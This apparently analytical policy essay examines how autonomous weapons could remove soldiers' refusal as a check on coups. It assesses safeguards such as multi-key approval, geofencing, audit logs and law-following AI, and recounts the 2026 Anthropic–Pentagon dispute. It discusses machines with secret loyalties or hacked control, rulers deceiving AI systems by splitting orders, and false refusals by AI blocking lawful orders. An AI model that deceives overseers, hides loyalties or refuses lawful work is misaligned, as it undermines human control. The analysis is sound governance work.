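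Replacing soldiers with machines would prevent the rape and looting that soldiers sometimes commit on their own initiative, but not the crimes that a government orders.

The record of obedience also understates how much refusal matters, because rulers try not to give orders that they expect soldiers to disobey. A president who thinks the army will refuse to close parliament never gives the order, so historians have no refusal to count. He could give the same order to machines without expecting them to refuse.

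However, soldiers' independence isn't always good for democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, and those needed soldiers' cooperation too. People still argue over whether Bolivia's army defended democracy or overthrew it when it pressed President Evo Morales to resign in 2019. Machines that reliably obeyed the law would protect an elected government from its generals. The danger comes from machines that obey one person, so safeguards have to distinguish obedience to a person from obedience to the law.

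### Who else could stop the machines?

Robots need mechanics, programmers, electricity and spare parts, and the people who provide these can refuse too. Their refusal should matter a great deal in a long campaign of repression. It matters less in a coup, which can be over within hours. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, and a robot can probably go that long without a mechanic. A ruler would also need fewer technicians than soldiers, which makes it easier to choose loyal ones. A ruler who imports the machines also depends on a foreign company or government, which may be harder to threaten than his own generals.

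Rebels can buy machines too, and a drone that costs a few hundred dollars can destroy a police vehicle. Rebels have also often made up for weak forces with surprise and political skill. But Stephan and Chenoweth's figures suggest that protesters lower their chances of success by taking up arms, since violent campaigns succeeded half as often as peaceful ones. Drone attacks on the police would probably also make the remaining human soldiers less willing to change sides.

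A more specialised army might be worse at controlling crowds. An artillery crew can leave its gun to guard the palace gates, but an automated gun that shoots down rockets can't. If armies replace soldiers with machines like that, a ruler could have more firepower but fewer guards. This would help protesters only until general-purpose robots could do guard duty.

The machines might also fail the ruler, because an enemy could hack them or they could turn out to obey the company that made them. Suppose the five machine units run the same software and there is a 10% chance that none of them obeys the ruler. The ruler then succeeds 87% of the time, still far more than the 65% with people alone. The chance of such a failure would have to reach about a third before an all-human army gave the ruler better odds.

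That comparison leaves out the risk that hacked machines will attack the ruler. He would then face a new guardianship dilemma, with a few programmers in place of the generals. A cautious dictator might therefore keep some human troops to guard against his robots and buy the robots from several suppliers.

### Can fear replace consent?

Automated repression might also provoke the revolt it was supposed to prevent. One reason, as Lyall and Wilson's argument about armoured vehicles suggests, is that people who meet only machines have little cause to cooperate with the government behind them. Roff accepts that a population might eventually rise up, but thinks a leader with oil money or foreign aid could survive anyway.

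Public anger threatens a ruler partly because it spreads to his soldiers, who have families in the crowd. It would not spread to machines. Machines could also provoke less anger, as the comment on Roff's article points out. Robots that don't need to shoot in self-defence could use non-lethal weapons, and might clear a square of protesters without creating martyrs.

Even so, forcing people to obey at gunpoint is a poor way to run a country. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, suggests that governments may depend less on popular support as robots replace soldiers and automated industry replaces taxpayers. One commenter replied that no number of robots could secure even a mine against a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby.

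Some governments have been willing to do that. For the others, the answer depends on how much they still need people to work. A ruler whose income comes from a few oilfields could ignore a general strike, but a ruler of South Korea could not as long as its shipyards and chip factories need workers.

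## What could do the work of a soldier's refusal?

An army that replaces soldiers with machines loses people who might refuse an illegal order. Most proposals to make up for this would spread control of the machines among more people or let outsiders see what the machines are doing. A more radical proposal is to build machines that refuse illegal orders.

### Limits on command

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. A legislature could write the limit into law, and the weapons' software could enforce it by accepting orders only from an assigned commander.

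In the previous section's example, a ruler needed seven of ten units to carry out a shocking order. If five of the units were machines that always obeyed him, he had a 47% chance of success. If each machine unit instead obeyed only its own commander, and each commander had the same 30% chance of obeying the ruler as a human unit, his chance would fall to 1%, the same as with no machines.

But a ruler can dismiss a commander who refuses. If he can replace each of the five once, with someone equally reluctant, his chance rises to 5%. If he can keep dismissing them until somebody agrees, it returns to 47%. The limit therefore does little unless something also slows dismissals, such as a rule requiring parliament's consent.

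The Pentagon may be moving in the opposite direction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general on 30 September 2026, according to an Intercept report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If that command directs the machines in operations, one officer could end up commanding a great deal of autonomous force.

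### Approval by several people

Forethought also suggests that several people should have to authorise the use of autonomous weapons. The software could require separate digital keys held by, for example, a general, a judge and a legislator. This would be far too slow for shooting down incoming missiles, but it could work for decisions such as sending a robot unit into a city.

The table assumes that each key-holder, independently of the others, has a 90% chance of being available in a real emergency and a 30% chance of approving an illegal order. Both figures are invented. The last column assumes that the ruler can reach everyone.

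| Keys needed | Enough holders available in an emergency | Illegal order approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 3% |

Requiring four keys out of five is better in both respects than relying on one person, so this safeguard need not make an army less ready to fight. But a ruler who appoints all five key-holders can choose people who will always agree. He could also order engineers to install software that needs no keys, unless changing the software requires the same approvals.

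### Bans on domestic use

A legislature could forbid the army to use autonomous weapons against the country's own population, and courts could punish violations, but the punishment might come only after a coup had succeeded. Forethought therefore mentions geofencing, which is software that stops a weapon from working in certain places. If geofencing kept military robots from firing in the capital, they would be of little use for seizing it.

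Any such ban needs exceptions, because an army has to be able to shoot down missiles over its own cities. An exception for weapons that can attack only missiles and drones seems fairly safe. An exception for national emergencies would be much more dangerous, because leaders often begin to seize power by declaring an emergency, as Yoon did in South Korea. A leader could also transfer the machines to a police force that the ban does not cover, or have engineers redraw the map.

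### Several suppliers

In its paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one company. Purchasing officials would apply the rule, and the legislature could refuse money for contracts that broke it. If one company built a secret loyalty into its machines, or hackers took them over, the other companies' machines might still be able to stop them.

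This does not stop a president from openly telling every supplier to make its machines obey him. It also makes each supplier easier to replace, so a company that objects to an order has less power to block the order.

### Logs for legislatures and courts

Forethought wants the US government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records. Software could search the logs and report suspicious behaviour to a special court or a congressional committee. An AI system creates records automatically and can write out its reasoning, so it may be easier to audit than an official who gives orders over the phone, although the written reasoning may be incomplete.

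Somebody still has to read the reports and act on them. That is hard because contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping the government's data, much military work is secret, and legislatures lack expert staff. Oversight inside the Pentagon has been weak too. According to Bot Mutiny, Congress's auditors found that the department's Responsible AI Working Council held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. They also found that in February 2026 seven of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI stood empty.

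A determined leader could classify the logs, dismiss the auditors or simply stop recording. Sending the records to another branch of government as they are made would help, because that branch would notice if they suddenly stopped. But even if legislators could see from a perfect log that robots were on their way to parliament, the log would not stop them.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that removing some of them takes more than one person, and that leaders may never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. This seems right but incomplete, because the safeguards also support each other. A leader who has to replace commanders, obtain keys and silence auditors will need more time and more accomplices.

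### Machines that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their users only within the law. An agent would refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law, no matter who gave the order. Older proposals involved translating particular laws into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can now work from the laws as written. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it already does on companies.

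Suppose a general orders such a system to send robots to remove lawmakers from parliament. The system would have to work out what the order involves, judge how likely it is to be illegal, and refuse if the risk is too high. Forethought lists several open questions about this, including which laws the system should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break them. A more modest requirement would be that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order, though that is also hard to assess.

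The developer would train the system to refuse certain orders, and the government could make this a condition of purchase. A leader could remove the safeguard by having the system retrained or by buying another one. He could also deceive it. A system that would refuse to fire on peaceful protesters might obey if its commander told it they were armed, or if he divided the operation into orders that each looked harmless.

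Anthropic has tried something similar with the constitution it uses to train its Claude models, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have usually needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic makes the request, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude is asked to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and acts openly.

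The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. The US military has used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national-security customers, so the passage on power may not apply where it would matter most. Even where it applies, training does not guarantee that a model will behave as its developer intended.

### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

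Replacing soldiers with machines that never refuse orders removes a check on the person who controls them, but a machine that may refuse is partly outside human control.

Supporters of law-following AI can reply that refusing an order is very different from taking command. If the robots refuse, the ruler can still send soldiers, but he needs soldiers who will obey. Armies also expect troops to refuse clearly criminal orders, and nobody considers those troops out of control.

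The case against letting machines refuse orders is strongest in war. If an air-defence battery wrongly refuses to fire, everyone it protects may die, and a thousand copies of the same program could all refuse at once. An enemy could learn what makes the machines refuse and create those conditions on purpose. The people who write the rules for refusal would also gain influence over an army without being elected.

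False refusals may be the biggest practical problem. Suppose an army gives 10,000 lawful orders for every unlawful one, and its machines wrongly refuse 1% of the lawful ones. Commanders would see about 100 false refusals for every unlawful order. They would reasonably demand a way to override the machines, and someone planning a coup would need the same override.

One way to reduce this problem is to let the machine refuse only a few kinds of order that armies rarely have a good reason to give, such as orders to arrest legislators or fire on an unarmed crowd. Another is to send any order it refuses to the key-holders, who could override the refusal, while the person who gave the order could not. Humans would then stay in control, but no one person would have complete control.

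Anthropic's constitution makes a different compromise. Claude may refuse to take part in something seriously wrong, but it may not deceive or sabotage its overseers or resist retraining. These limits protect people against a model that has bad values but is convinced it is right. They also mean that a ruler who controlled the training could remove the model's objections, which would be much harder to do with a colonel's.

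### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute broke out over a less ambitious safeguard, a supplier's contract. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude Gov since March 2025 on terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws did not address.

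On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

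Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other suppliers. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, an under secretary sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

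OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. By September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

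Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

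On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

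According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

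### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is about democratic control. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that decisions about the armed forces belong to the president and the American people, not to technology executives. Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical worry, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call in real time for an exception to the company's restrictions.

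Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and that it understood its models' weaknesses better than the Pentagon did. It also offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once it was running on the military's systems. The company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it.

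According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon then shifted to the concern that the company could modify each new version before delivery. This is harder to dismiss, because a company could train its next model to refuse certain military tasks. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but the tests may miss a refusal that only an unusual order would trigger. The same concern could make law-following AI hard to sell to an army, since a model that refuses illegal orders might also refuse a lawful one at a critical moment.

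The government is right that company executives are a poor choice to decide how a democracy fights. Nobody elected them, and another company may have no objections. Contract terms are also weak protection if the supplier cannot see whether the customer obeys them. But an "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself. This is a good reason for Congress to set the limits.

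### What Congress has done

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so it is the obvious place for such limits. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's version for fiscal year 2027. The provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe it as a response to the military's growing use of AI and autonomous weapons.

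By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). That month the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the final act.

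A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. It had no bill number yet, so it was not law. Kelly's provision will bind the Pentagon only if it is in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

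A law would be harder to remove than a directive or a contract, because a president would need Congress to repeal it. He could still break it and leave the courts to respond. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Judges may be just as reluctant to interfere with how the Pentagon uses AI.
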